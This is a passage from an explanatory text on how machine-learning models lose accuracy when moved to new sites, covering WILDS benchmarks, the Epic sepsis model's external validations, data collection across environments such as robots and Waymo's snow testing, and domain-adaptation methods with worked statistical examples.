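| Biological activity of molecules | Molecular frameworks | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| Toxicity of online comments | Worst group, by the identity mentioned | Accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Star ratings of product reviews | Reviewers, 10th percentile | Accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Completion of program code | Code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

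Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which accuracy fell substantially, so the table is no guide to how common such losses are.

In the camera-trap task, the size of the measured loss depends heavily on the metric. The team trained on pictures from 243 cameras and tested on 48 others. Average accuracy fell from 75.7% to 71.6%, but macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each species, fell by 16 points. Macro F1 gives a rare species as much weight as a common one, whereas accuracy counts every picture equally, and about a third of the pictures contain no animal. An ecologist who looked only at accuracy would miss most of the loss, and rare species are often the ones that matter most for conservation.

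The team used another 32 cameras to choose between versions of the model. On these, average accuracy was 62.7%, nine points lower than on the test cameras, although macro F1 was higher at 37.4%. The team had assigned cameras to the groups at random, but the groups still differed in their share of empty pictures and mix of species, which caused part of the difference in scores. Even a few dozen sites can therefore give an unrepresentative score.

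For the tumour task, the team took ten slides of lymph-node tissue from each of five Dutch hospitals and cut them into small patches. They trained the model on patches from three hospitals, used the fourth hospital to choose between versions of the model, and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. A developer who had tested only at the fourth hospital would have expected a much smaller loss. The team picked the fifth because its images looked the most different, so its score is closer to a stress test than to a forecast for a typical hospital.

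The 93.2% also overstates accuracy on new slides, because it was measured on patches from the same slides as the training patches. The gap of 23 points therefore includes the effect of moving to new slides as well as to a new hospital. The size of the gap is uncertain too, because accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten training runs that differed only in the random seed.

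### Choosing the score to compare with

A model may score lower at a new site simply because the cases there are harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a wheat-head detector trained in Europe and tested in North America. If wheat grows more densely in the test fields, the heads are harder to tell apart, and even a detector trained on those fields would do worse. To isolate the effect of the shift, they compare two models on the same target data, one trained with some examples from the target and one without.

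On the satellite task, the choice of baseline considerably changes the measured loss. The model trained on images from before 2013 had a worst-region accuracy of 57.4% on held-out images from those years and about 33% on images from 2016 onwards, a loss of about 25 points. A model also trained on some of the later images reached only 48.6% on them, and measured against that figure, the loss due to the shift is about 16 points. The second model had to learn both periods, so 48.6% may understate the accuracy that is possible. The difference between regions appeared only on the later images, so a test that varied the place but not the year would have missed it.

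Sometimes the comparison shows that the shift did not cause the low accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested a model that predicted whether pedestrians stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Its accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations. Models trained only on the groups with the worst results did no better. The team suspects that the records for those groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing, in which case more data of the same kind would not help.

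An operator deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know how well it scores in the target environment, whatever explains the score. Comparing it with a model trained on target data matters later, when the operator decides whether to pay for more data. On the tumour task, there was good reason to get local data, because adding a single slide from the fifth hospital to the training set raised accuracy on that hospital's other slides from 71.0% to 82.9%.

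### Whether accuracy at home predicts accuracy elsewhere

Labelling data at every possible site is expensive, so developers would like to rely on the scores they already have. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues tested how far such scores carry over in the easiest case, where the new test set is meant to match the old one. They rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

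The team concluded that the new images were slightly harder. If models had instead become fitted to the old test sets through years of reuse, the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. But each extra point on the original test set went with more than one extra point on the new one. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the old test set was still a good way to choose a model, although it overstated how accurate that model would be.

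*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same regularity under larger shifts. Across many models, accuracy on familiar data was strongly correlated with accuracy on unfamiliar data for variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the WILDS satellite and camera-trap tasks, and a synthetic task on the position of objects. The relation held across different model designs, settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training. A developer who has tested a dozen models on both familiar data and data from a new site can estimate a thirteenth model's accuracy at that site from its accuracy on the familiar data.

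This result concerns the ranking of the models. The satellite and camera-trap models each lose about 16 points in the WILDS comparison, and the model that is most accurate in the original environment may still be too inaccurate to use in the new one. The developer also needs labelled data from the new site to fit the line.

Miller and colleagues found the correlation to be weaker on the tumour task and on some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 images. In Koh and colleagues' results on the tumour task, lower accuracy at the training hospitals even went with higher accuracy at the fifth hospital. Choosing the model's settings by accuracy at the training hospitals gave 98.7% there and 65.8% at the fifth hospital, while choosing them by accuracy at the fourth hospital gave 93.2% and 70.3%. With ten runs of each, the difference at the fifth hospital could still be chance.

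The rule also seems to fail for the 50 retrained ImageNet models in the previous section, but their home scores were all within a few tenths of a point of one another. A correlation can hold across models that range from poor to excellent without helping to rank models that score almost the same. Operators can therefore use a home score to rule out a weak model, but it is little help in choosing between two strong ones. Shortcuts can also reverse the ranking, as in the cue example.

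### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic record software that covers 54% of patients in the United States, according to its chief executive. In 2018 it released a model that uses those records to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, and its documentation reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83.

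In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, well below the range Epic had reported. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the results at the hospital's own alarm threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested. The model detected 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct. Of the stays with no alarm, 95% involved no sepsis, compared with 93% of all stays.

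Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team and had left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would have missed more than the two-thirds of sepsis cases that the model already missed, and it would not have changed the area under the curve. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, because the study did not test a tuned model. Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Those patients are 7% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, and the researchers cited the same 7% as evidence that the model added little.

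Michigan's team also used a different definition of sepsis, based on criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare, whereas Epic had relied on billing codes. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one team member's view that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The fall from at least 0.76 to 0.63 therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change in the definition of sepsis, and the study cannot separate their effects.

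Later tests showed that Michigan was not an isolated case. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an average of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between the results. One of the three covered nine hospitals, and the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Hospitals with many such patients most need a warning system, and the average would have overstated the model's accuracy there.

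A high score could also have been misleading, because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. These orders reflect what doctors already suspect, as does the time of a blood test in the kidney model. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study that counted only predictions made before treatment and found that the model could not tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Validation of any early-warning system needs this restriction, because a warning after treatment has no value.

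### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can retrain on their own records. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems immediately after each introduced the new version.

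| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that are correct at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version was better than the old one at every site. The old one, which ran silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version kept most of its performance, scoring 0.80 to 0.90, when the team counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

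The thresholds differ so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases, possibly far fewer. The team left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the other cases catches only about 42% overall.

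All four systems had retrained the model on their own patients, so a hospital that installs the standard version cannot rely on those results. In a 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues silently tested the standard version at three Boston-area hospitals. It had an area under the curve of 0.86 across 31,951 stays, which is within the range of the retrained models.

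The same predictions scored only 0.62 when the team analysed them another way. The usual method uses one prediction per patient: the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients who develop sepsis, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore ignores false alarms earlier in a septic patient's stay. Patients without sepsis also have less time to set off a false alarm, because their median stay is 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

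In the second analysis, the team checked for each hour of a stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours. This gave 24 false alarms for every correct one, compared with six by the usual method. Many hospitals mute repeat alarms for some hours. When the team simulated this, the score dropped to 0.53, close to chance, because an early false alarm often silenced a later correct one. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. Their models were retrained, but their method also differed, so the gap between the studies does not measure the benefit of retraining. The hourly figures are more relevant for staffing because nurses and doctors receive individual alarms.

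The new version's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained it on records from early 2023 at nine Massachusetts hospitals and ran it silently at the same hospitals in 2024. The area under the curve was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. The model, hospitals and patients were the same each time, so the 0.09 range came from the definition alone. A developer's score and a hospital's score are therefore comparable only if both use the same definition.

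The test data came from a later period, so the results show that the model still worked a year later, but not how it would do at a tenth hospital. Scores were similar at academic, community and small rural hospitals, at 0.88 to 0.90 under the definition used in training. They varied much more by type of patient, and the score was only 0.75 for people admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. The overall score of 0.89 is higher because two-thirds of all visits ended without admission, and those patients are easy to tell apart from the seriously ill. The Boston preprint reports a similar pattern by age, with a score of 0.86 overall but 0.75 for patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. A model can therefore fail for one group of patients within a single hospital, so hospitals need separate scores for their main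 patient groups as much as developers need separate scores for each site.

A silent run stops being representative once staff see the alarms. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to help identify sepsis, so the alarm itself can help cause a patient to be labelled as having sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the launch. But their hospitals had already been using the older model's alarms. A hospital that introduces alarms for the first time may see a larger effect, which only monitoring after launch can detect.

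## Collecting data from more environments

If a model loses too much accuracy at new sites, its developers can label more examples from the environments they already have or collect data from new ones. A thousand more pictures from one camera cost much less than a hundred from each of ten new cameras, but they usually improve accuracy less at a camera that isn't in the training data.

### Why new environments count for more than new examples

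As the cue example showed, more examples from one environment do not weaken a shortcut, but examples from elsewhere can, and the effect grows with the number of environments. Suppose 1,000 cues have no real connection to the answer, but each has an even chance of predicting it well in any one environment, regardless of how it does in the others. About 500 will work in the first environment, about 31 in all of the first five, and about one in all of the first ten. Real environments are less independent than this. If two hospitals buy the same scanner, a cue that comes from the scanner will work in both, so the second hospital eliminates fewer cues than the calculation suggests.

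Statistical guarantees also depend on the number of environments. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, treat each environment as one random draw, much as ordinary learning theory treats each example. In the simplest case, engineers fix a robot's controller in advance and test it in N random environments. With 95% confidence, its true failure rate exceeds the measured one by at most

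√(ln 20 / 2N)

which is about 12 percentage points for 100 environments and 4 points for 1,000. Repeating the test in the same environments does not increase N. A controller trained on those environments may have become too closely fitted to them, so the bound then includes a penalty for complexity. For a simulated ground robot that avoids obstacles, 1,000 training environments were enough to guarantee an average of at least 87.9% of crossings without a collision in new ones. The basic guarantee holds only if the new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments, although the team also gives a version that relaxes this.

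### A robot trained in 32 places

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues measured how much variety a robot needs in its training data. They used imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy actions people demonstrate. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, which they could carry between locations without a robot. In one task, the robot picks up a bottle, tilts it over a mug and sets it on a red coaster. In another, it picks up a computer mouse and places it facing forward on a mouse pad. Testers gave up to three points for each step and divided the total by the maximum, so a perfect score was 1.

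The team recorded demonstrations in 32 places, each with a different object, and trained models on subsets of them. They tested each model in eight new places with two unfamiliar objects in each, and shuffled the order of the models to limit the testers' bias. Scores rose with the number of training places, but for a given number of places, using all the demonstrations was hardly better than using a quarter of them. With 8, 16 and 32 places, performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per place.

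The improvement roughly followed a power law. If S is the score and N the number of places, then

1 − S = β · N^(−α)

where β and α are constants that the team estimated from the results. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −α. For the mouse task, the fitted line predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places. With 32 places and 50 demonstrations in each, the score was 0.933. If that result lies close to the line, the shortfall drops from 0.067 to 0.01 as the number of places grows 37-fold, which makes α about 0.5. In other words, the shortfall would fall with roughly the square root of the number of places.

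Lin and colleagues have not tested the prediction, which is far outside the range of their data. They fitted each line to six points, too few to show whether some errors would remain no matter how many places they added.

Four people then collected data for two new tasks in one afternoon, using the same method of 32 places with 50 demonstrations each.

| Task | Average score | Success rate in new places | Standard deviation between places |
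|---|---|---|---|
| Pour from a bottle | 0.922 | 85.0% | 19.4 points |
| Arrange a mouse | 0.933 | 92.5% | 9.7 points |
| Fold a towel | 0.950 | 87.5% | 17.1 points |
| Unplug a charger | 0.887 | 90.0% | 14.1 points |

The average success rate is close to 90%, but it comes from only eight test places, the same eight for all four tasks. For the pouring task, the variation between places gives a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 100% for the average. An operator with one building also cares about the variation itself, because the robot may do much worse than average in that building.

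The team also tested new objects and new places separately. With demonstrations of only eight objects, the robot scored above 0.8 on unfamiliar objects in a familiar place. Adding places improved scores more slowly, so new places were harder for the robot than new objects in these tasks. Recording several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made little difference once there were 16. The team therefore recommends recording one object per place, in as many places as possible.

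These numbers do not apply to every task. In Beery and colleagues' camera-trap study, going from two cameras to ten made little difference to accuracy at new locations. Lin's team notes that harder manipulation tasks may need more than 50 demonstrations per place.

A larger project gave a similar result in people's homes. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in *π0.5* (2025) that its mobile robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Performance improved as the company increased the number of training locations to about 100, at which point the model did nearly as well as one trained partly on data from the test homes. But the mobile robots supplied only a small part of the training data. The rest included recordings from other kinds of robot and material from the web, so 100 homes alone might not have been enough.

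### The cost of halving the failure rate

Suppose a model trained in 10 environments fails in 20% of cases in new ones, and its failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training environments. With N training environments, the failure rate is then 20% × √(10/N).

| Training environments | Failure rate in new environments |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
| 40 | 10% |
| 160 | 5% |
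| 640 | 2.5% |
| 4,000 | 1% |

Each halving of the failure rate takes four times as many environments. The first 30 additional environments prevent ten failures per 100 cases, and the next 120 prevent five. In general, halving the failure rate multiplies the number of environments needed by 2^(1/α), which is 2 if α is 1 and 16 if α is 0.25. A developer who already has 40 environments can estimate α before collecting more, by training models on random sets of 5, 10 and 20 and testing each model on the same held-out environments.

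Random collection takes many more environments to cover rare conditions. Suppose 1% of environments have snow. A developer who picks 160 environments at random will find snow in one or two of them on average, and has a 20% chance of finding none. If only snowy environments improve the model's performance in snow, and the same curve applies, reaching a 10% failure rate in snow takes 40 snowy environments. A developer would need to pick about 4,000 environments at random to get those 40, but could collect just the 40 by looking for snow.

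Combinations of conditions are even rarer. If 30% of driving is at night and 2% passes road works, and the three conditions are independent, snow at night beside road works occurs in about one case in 17,000. Developers can't collect 40 environments for every such combination, so they have to hope that the model can combine what it learned from snow, darkness and road works separately, and test a few combinations to check.

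### Choosing what to collect next

A developer can compare conditions by how much the next batch of data from each would reduce the overall failure rate. To calculate this, the developer needs each condition's share of use, number of training environments so far and current failure rate. The table gives an invented example that applies the square-root rule within each condition.

| Condition | Share of use | Environments so far | Failure rate | Overall reduction from ten more |
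|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 100 | 4% | 0.15 points |
| Night | 18% | 20 | 12% | 0.40 points |
| Snow | 2% | 2 | 40% | 0.47 points |

Snow is the first priority for new data even though it makes up only 2% of use, because the model has seen so little of it. If collecting data from a snowy environment costs 50% more than from a night one, night becomes better value, unless mistakes in snow do several times as much harm. Even with data from ten more snowy environments, the failure rate in snow would still be about 16%, so the operator might have to keep the system out of snow anyway.

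This method treats the conditions as separate, but night images may also help the model in snow, where contrast is poor. Developers can only find out how much by running a trial. The method also covers only conditions that somebody has thought to list. To find others, a developer can retrain the model with several random seeds, run the copies on unlabelled data from the new sites, and label the cases on which they disagree. This will miss any shortcut that all the copies share.

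The equipment used for collection can also limit which environments the data covers. The hand-held gripper in the robot study calculates its position from camera images, and this tracking can fail in dark places or in front of blank walls. Lin's team discarded at most 2% of the demonstrations when they recorded many objects in one place, but 11% to 13% when they recorded one object in 32 places. If the discarded recordings came mostly from dark or bare rooms, the final dataset contains too few of those rooms. Developers should therefore count environments after discarding unusable data, and check which conditions the discarded data came from.

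People also tend to start every demonstration the same way. The same team advises collectors to vary the gripper's starting height and angle each time, because otherwise the trained robot works only from a few starting positions. This takes almost no extra effort, unlike traveling to a new place.

### Simulated environments and randomised images

Simulation makes it easy to train on many environments. Majumdar and colleagues trained on 1,000 computer-generated obstacle courses. For a small drone, the guarantee from the simulated courses was that an average of 88.6% of flights would avoid a collision. In real flights through unfamiliar obstacles, the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. That agrees with the guarantee, but 20 trials are too few to confirm it closely, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The drone also used simulated depth readings during these flights,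 so they did not test whether the controller would work with a real depth sensor.

Simulated images usually differ from real ones in texture, light and noise, and a model can learn to rely on details that exist only in the simulation. One remedy is to vary those details at random, even unrealistically, so that a real image looks like one more variation. Tobin and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, trained a network to locate simple objects on a table using only simulated images with random colours, textures, lights and camera positions. The network located objects in real images to within about 1.5 centimetres.

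The theory behind the cue example explains why this can work. A colour or texture that changes at random in every image predicts nothing, so using it does not reduce the model's training error. Randomisation helps only with features the programmer varies. If every simulated pedestrian stands upright, random clothing will not prepare the model for someone who has fallen. Developers therefore still need real test data, preferably from the conditions they simulated for lack of real examples.

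### Whether web-scale models generalise or have seen it before

A collection of hundreds of millions of web images contains far more environments than any developer could visit. The best-known test of such a collection is CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text from the web (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). On the ordinary ImageNet test, CLIP and a standard network trained on ImageNet both scored 76.2%. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2% and the standard network 25.2%.

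CLIP might have learned what objects look like in any style, or its training set might have contained so many sketches that the test was not new to it. The OpenAI team took the second possibility seriously. CLIP correctly classified only 88% of a classic set of handwritten digits, fewer than a simple classifier trained on the raw pixels. The team searched the training data and found almost no images that resembled the digits.

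In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues later removed the web images closest to the test images, until the remaining ones were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training images are. They then trained CLIP again on the rest. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies of the test images do not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

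That left many drawings and paintings in the training set. A second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, kept whole styles out of training. Models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions, and the researchers concluded that examples of the same style account for a significant part of CLIP's performance. The two results are compatible because CLIP can recognise a new sketch without having been trained on a near-copy, but it needs to have been trained on other sketches.

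The dispute matters most to operators when their target conditions are rare on the web. People post many photographs of streets at night but few of the inside of a particular factory's furnace, so a model trained on web-scale data may need little extra data for night streets and a great deal for the furnace.

Pretraining can also reduce the number of environments a developer has to visit. In the robot study, Lin's team fine-tuned a pretrained image network on the demonstrations, and the robot scored 0.90 on the pouring task. It scored 0.03 when the network was not pretrained, and 0.00 when the network was pretrained but not fine-tuned. The 32 places were therefore enough only when the network had already been trained on a much larger and more varied set of images.

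### Waymo's preparation for snow

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has spent years testing its cars in snow. It first built its service in warm cities such as Phoenix and Los Angeles, where ordinary driving yields hardly any snow, so it sent cars to snowier places. According to Fortune's *Alphabet’s Waymo Plans to Test Self-Driving Cars in Snowy Conditions* (2017), Waymo ran tests near Lake Tahoe in 2012, when it was still a Google project, and again in 2017, then added Michigan later that year to see how its cars would respond to snow, sleet and ice.

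Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes snow as a range of conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout, with slush, icy patches and banks of snow at the roadside. By then, test cars had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy places, including Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. Even this deliberate collection was small compared with the more than 100 million miles Waymo's cars had covered without a driver. Engineers used closed courses for extreme events, such as losing grip on ice, and simulation for rare ones, such as heavy snow in New Orleans. Because training data cannot help a camera covered in slush, they also fitted heaters and cleaning equipment to the sensors.

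Targeting data collection this way is sensible, but the account reports mileage but not failure rates, so readers cannot tell how much each additional winter improved the system or how close it is to being good enough.

Developers also depend on the weather to collect data on snow. Waymo brought its newest vans to Denver partly to prepare for winter, but the city then had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century, as Metzger reported in Westword. The company told Denver7 that data from snowier cities would benefit the whole fleet (Fish, 2026, *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*). That is plausible for braking on ice, which depends little on the city, but less so for how cities clear and close roads. A Waymo representative told Hunt (2026) that the company was still learning how each city responds to snow.

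Waymo (2026) announced in February that its sixth-generation system would allow it to expand into places with extreme winter weather, and it has since moved into colder cities. In September 2026 it began carrying passengers in a 60-square-mile area of Denver (CBS News, *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver*). In October it started tests in Detroit with nobody behind the wheel (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*). Employees were to be the first riders there, and *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026) gives no date for a public launch.

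A self-driving car service can operate in a snowy city before it operates in snow. On 23 November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that Waymo was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter driving conditions, 14 years after the first tests at Tahoe.

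## Adapting a trained model to a new site

An operator who knows where a model will run can adjust it using data from that site, which is called *domain adaptation*. This differs from *domain generalisation*, which means training a model to work in environments not represented in its training data. The choice of adaptation method depends first on what data the operator has from the new site.

| Data from the new site | Method | What has to hold | How it fails |
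|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases | Fine-tuning | The labelled cases resemble those to come | The model fits the peculiarities of a small sample |
| Labelled cases | Recalibration | The model still ranks cases well | A poor ranking stays poor |
| Unlabelled cases | Reweighting | Pure covariate shift, and old data from every condition | A few examples carry most of the weight |
| Unlabelled cases | Label-shift correction | Pure label shift | A change in the false-alarm rate looks like a change in prevalence |
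| Unlabelled cases | Feature alignment | Cases with the same features have the same answer at both sites | Alignment matches sick patients with healthy ones |
| Unlabelled cases | Self-training | The model is mostly right at the new site | The model learns its own mistakes |
| The live stream only | Test-time adaptation | Recent inputs contain the usual mix of cases | A run of similar cases distorts the answers |
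| Nothing | Domain generalisation | What held at every training site holds at the new one | A shortcut held at every training site too |

### Labels from the new site

Fine-tuning on local cases is the most direct method. The developer continues the model's training on them, usually with smaller adjustments than before, so that a few hundred examples do not overwrite what the model learned from many thousands. With very few labelled cases, retraining only the network's final layer is safer. The operator also needs to set aside some labelled cases for testing.

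Fine-tuning often works well, as the earlier results on night-time pedestrians and the WILDS tumour task showed. But a fine-tuned model can pick up a local shortcut, and it may become worse at the old site. An operator with two sites should test the model at both or keep a separate copy for each.

If the developer trains on old and new cases together, the old ones can swamp the new. With 10,000 old images and 200 new ones, the new site supplies only 2% of the data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, analyse training that minimises a weighted average instead:

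α × (error on new cases) + (1 − α) × (error on old cases)

With α = 0.5, each new image counts as much as 50 old ones. The best α depends on how much labelled data each site has and how much the sites differ. In a test on sentiment classification, intermediate values of α did better than using only the old data, using only the new data or counting every example equally.

*Recalibration* leaves the model alone and corrects the probabilities it produces. A common version fits two numbers, a and b, to the local cases:

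log-odds(corrected risk) = a + b × log-odds(original risk)

In the earlier example of a risk score that moves from a hospital with 20% prevalence to a clinic with 2%, the right values are a = −2.5 and b = 1, which change a predicted risk of 90% to 42%. Fitting two numbers takes far fewer labels than fitting a whole network, but 1,000 patients at the clinic would still include only about 20 with the disease.

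If b is positive, recalibration does not change the model's ranking of patients, so the area under the ROC curve stays the same. Recalibration therefore could not have improved the area of 0.63 that the first Epic sepsis model scored at Michigan.

### Reweighting a thousand images

Labels are expensive, but a new site usually produces unlabelled images from the first day. If the new site differs only in its mix of conditions, the developer can use these images to reweight the old labelled ones, giving more weight to conditions that are more common at the new site. The weight of each old image is its condition's share of images at the new site divided by that condition's share at the old one. For example, if 10% of the old images were taken at night and the new site takes 60% of its images at night, each old night image gets a weight of 6.

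| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 900 | 100 |
| Share at the old site | 90% | 10% |
| Share at the new site | 40% | 60% |
| Weight per image | 0.44 | 6 |
| Total weight | 400 | 600 |

The weighted set has the right mix, but 100 images now carry 60% of the weight. Statisticians express the loss of precision as an *effective sample size*, where w is the weight of each image:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.44² + 100 × 6²) ≈ 265

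The 1,000 old images are therefore about as useful as 265 images from the new site. If only 1% of them had been taken at night, they would be about as useful as 28.

Reweighting is useful for measuring accuracy as well as for training. For the earlier day-and-night detector, the weighted test score would be 80%, the correct figure for the new site. Its 95% margin of error would be about 5 points, compared with 2.5 points for 1,000 labelled images from the new site. The benefit in training is less certain, because a large network that already classifies every training image correctly has little error left to reweight.

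When nobody has recorded the conditions, the developer can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones. If the training set has equal numbers of each, and the classifier gives an image probability p of coming from the new site, the image's weight is p/(1 − p). For example, if a pool has 1,000 old and 1,000 new images, and 600 of its 700 night images are new, then p for a night image is 6/7 and the weight is again 6.

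The method requires some overlap between the sites as well as a pure covariate shift. If the old site has no night images, reweighting its other images cannot make up for the gap. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example showing that adaptation is impossible without overlap or another assumption in its place.

### Estimating prevalence from unlabelled cases

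If the sites differ only in how common the disease is, an operator can estimate local prevalence from the alarms alone. The risk score in the earlier example raises an alarm for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. At the clinic, it raises an alarm for 11.6% of all patients. The share who are sick is then

(alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) = (0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 2%

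The operator can use this figure to correct the predicted risks, as in recalibration but without labels. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations, based on how often the model mistook each class for each of the others at the old site.

The estimate needs data from many patients. With 1,000, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, which is larger than the 2% prevalence. The estimate is also sensitive to any change in how diseased or healthy patients look. If the clinic's different equipment raised the false-alarm rate to 11%, the formula would give a prevalence of 3.2% instead of 2%. If the rate fell to 8%, the result would be negative. A negative result is a sign that the shift is not a pure label shift, but 3.2% is plausible, so the operator could miss the error.

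### What low error at the old site guarantees

Ben-David's team also asked how large the error at a new site can be when there are no labels from it. Their answer applies to yes-or-no classification. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in a given class satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + 4√[(2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

Here ε_S is the error rate at the old site (the source) and ε_T is the error rate at the new one (the target). The *divergence*, d, measures the differences between the two sites that models in this class can detect. Half of d is the largest gap, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree at the old site and how often they disagree at the new one. The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating d from only m unlabelled images per site. It grows with V, the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible the class is.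 λ is the smallest sum of the two sites' error rates that any single model in the class achieves.

Suppose a detector is used only to determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, and night images rise from 10% to 60% of the total. The next table assumes a simple class with a VC dimension of 10, a million unlabelled images from each site, and 95% confidence.

| Term | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
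| Error at the old site | 7.5% | 5% of day images and 30% of night images |
| Half the divergence | 50% | Two models could agree on every day image and disagree on every night image |
| Sampling allowance | 7% | The square-root formula |
| λ | 10% | Assumes that some model errs on 5% of images at each site |
| Bound on the error at the new site | about 74% | |
| Actual error at the new site | 20% | 5% of day images and 30% of night images |

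The bound is correct but too loose for an operator to plan with. For a flexible network, it usually gives no information. With a VC dimension of a million and the same images, for example, the sampling allowance alone is far above 100%.

The divergence also includes differences that do not matter to the task. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell the two sites apart. The fewer mistakes the classifier makes, the larger the divergence. Zech and colleagues' network identified the hospital almost perfectly, which would put half the divergence close to 1, so the bound would allow any error rate. Yet their pneumonia model trained on NIH images performed only slightly worse at Mount Sinai.

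The bound is more useful as a guide to what can go wrong. An operator can measure every term except λ without labels from the new site. If the correct answers have changed at the new site, no single model does well at both sites, so λ is large even if the images look similar. For the cat-and-dog classifier whose labels all flip, λ is 1.

### Aligning features, and why it can fail

The early layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the final layer turns these into an answer. *Feature alignment* changes the early layers so that the features look the same at both sites, which reduces the divergence. In a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), a second classifier learns to identify the site from the features. Training adjusts the early layers so that the final layer answers correctly on the labelled old images and the second classifier fails. CORAL, a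 simpler method, penalises differences between the two sites' feature means and covariances.

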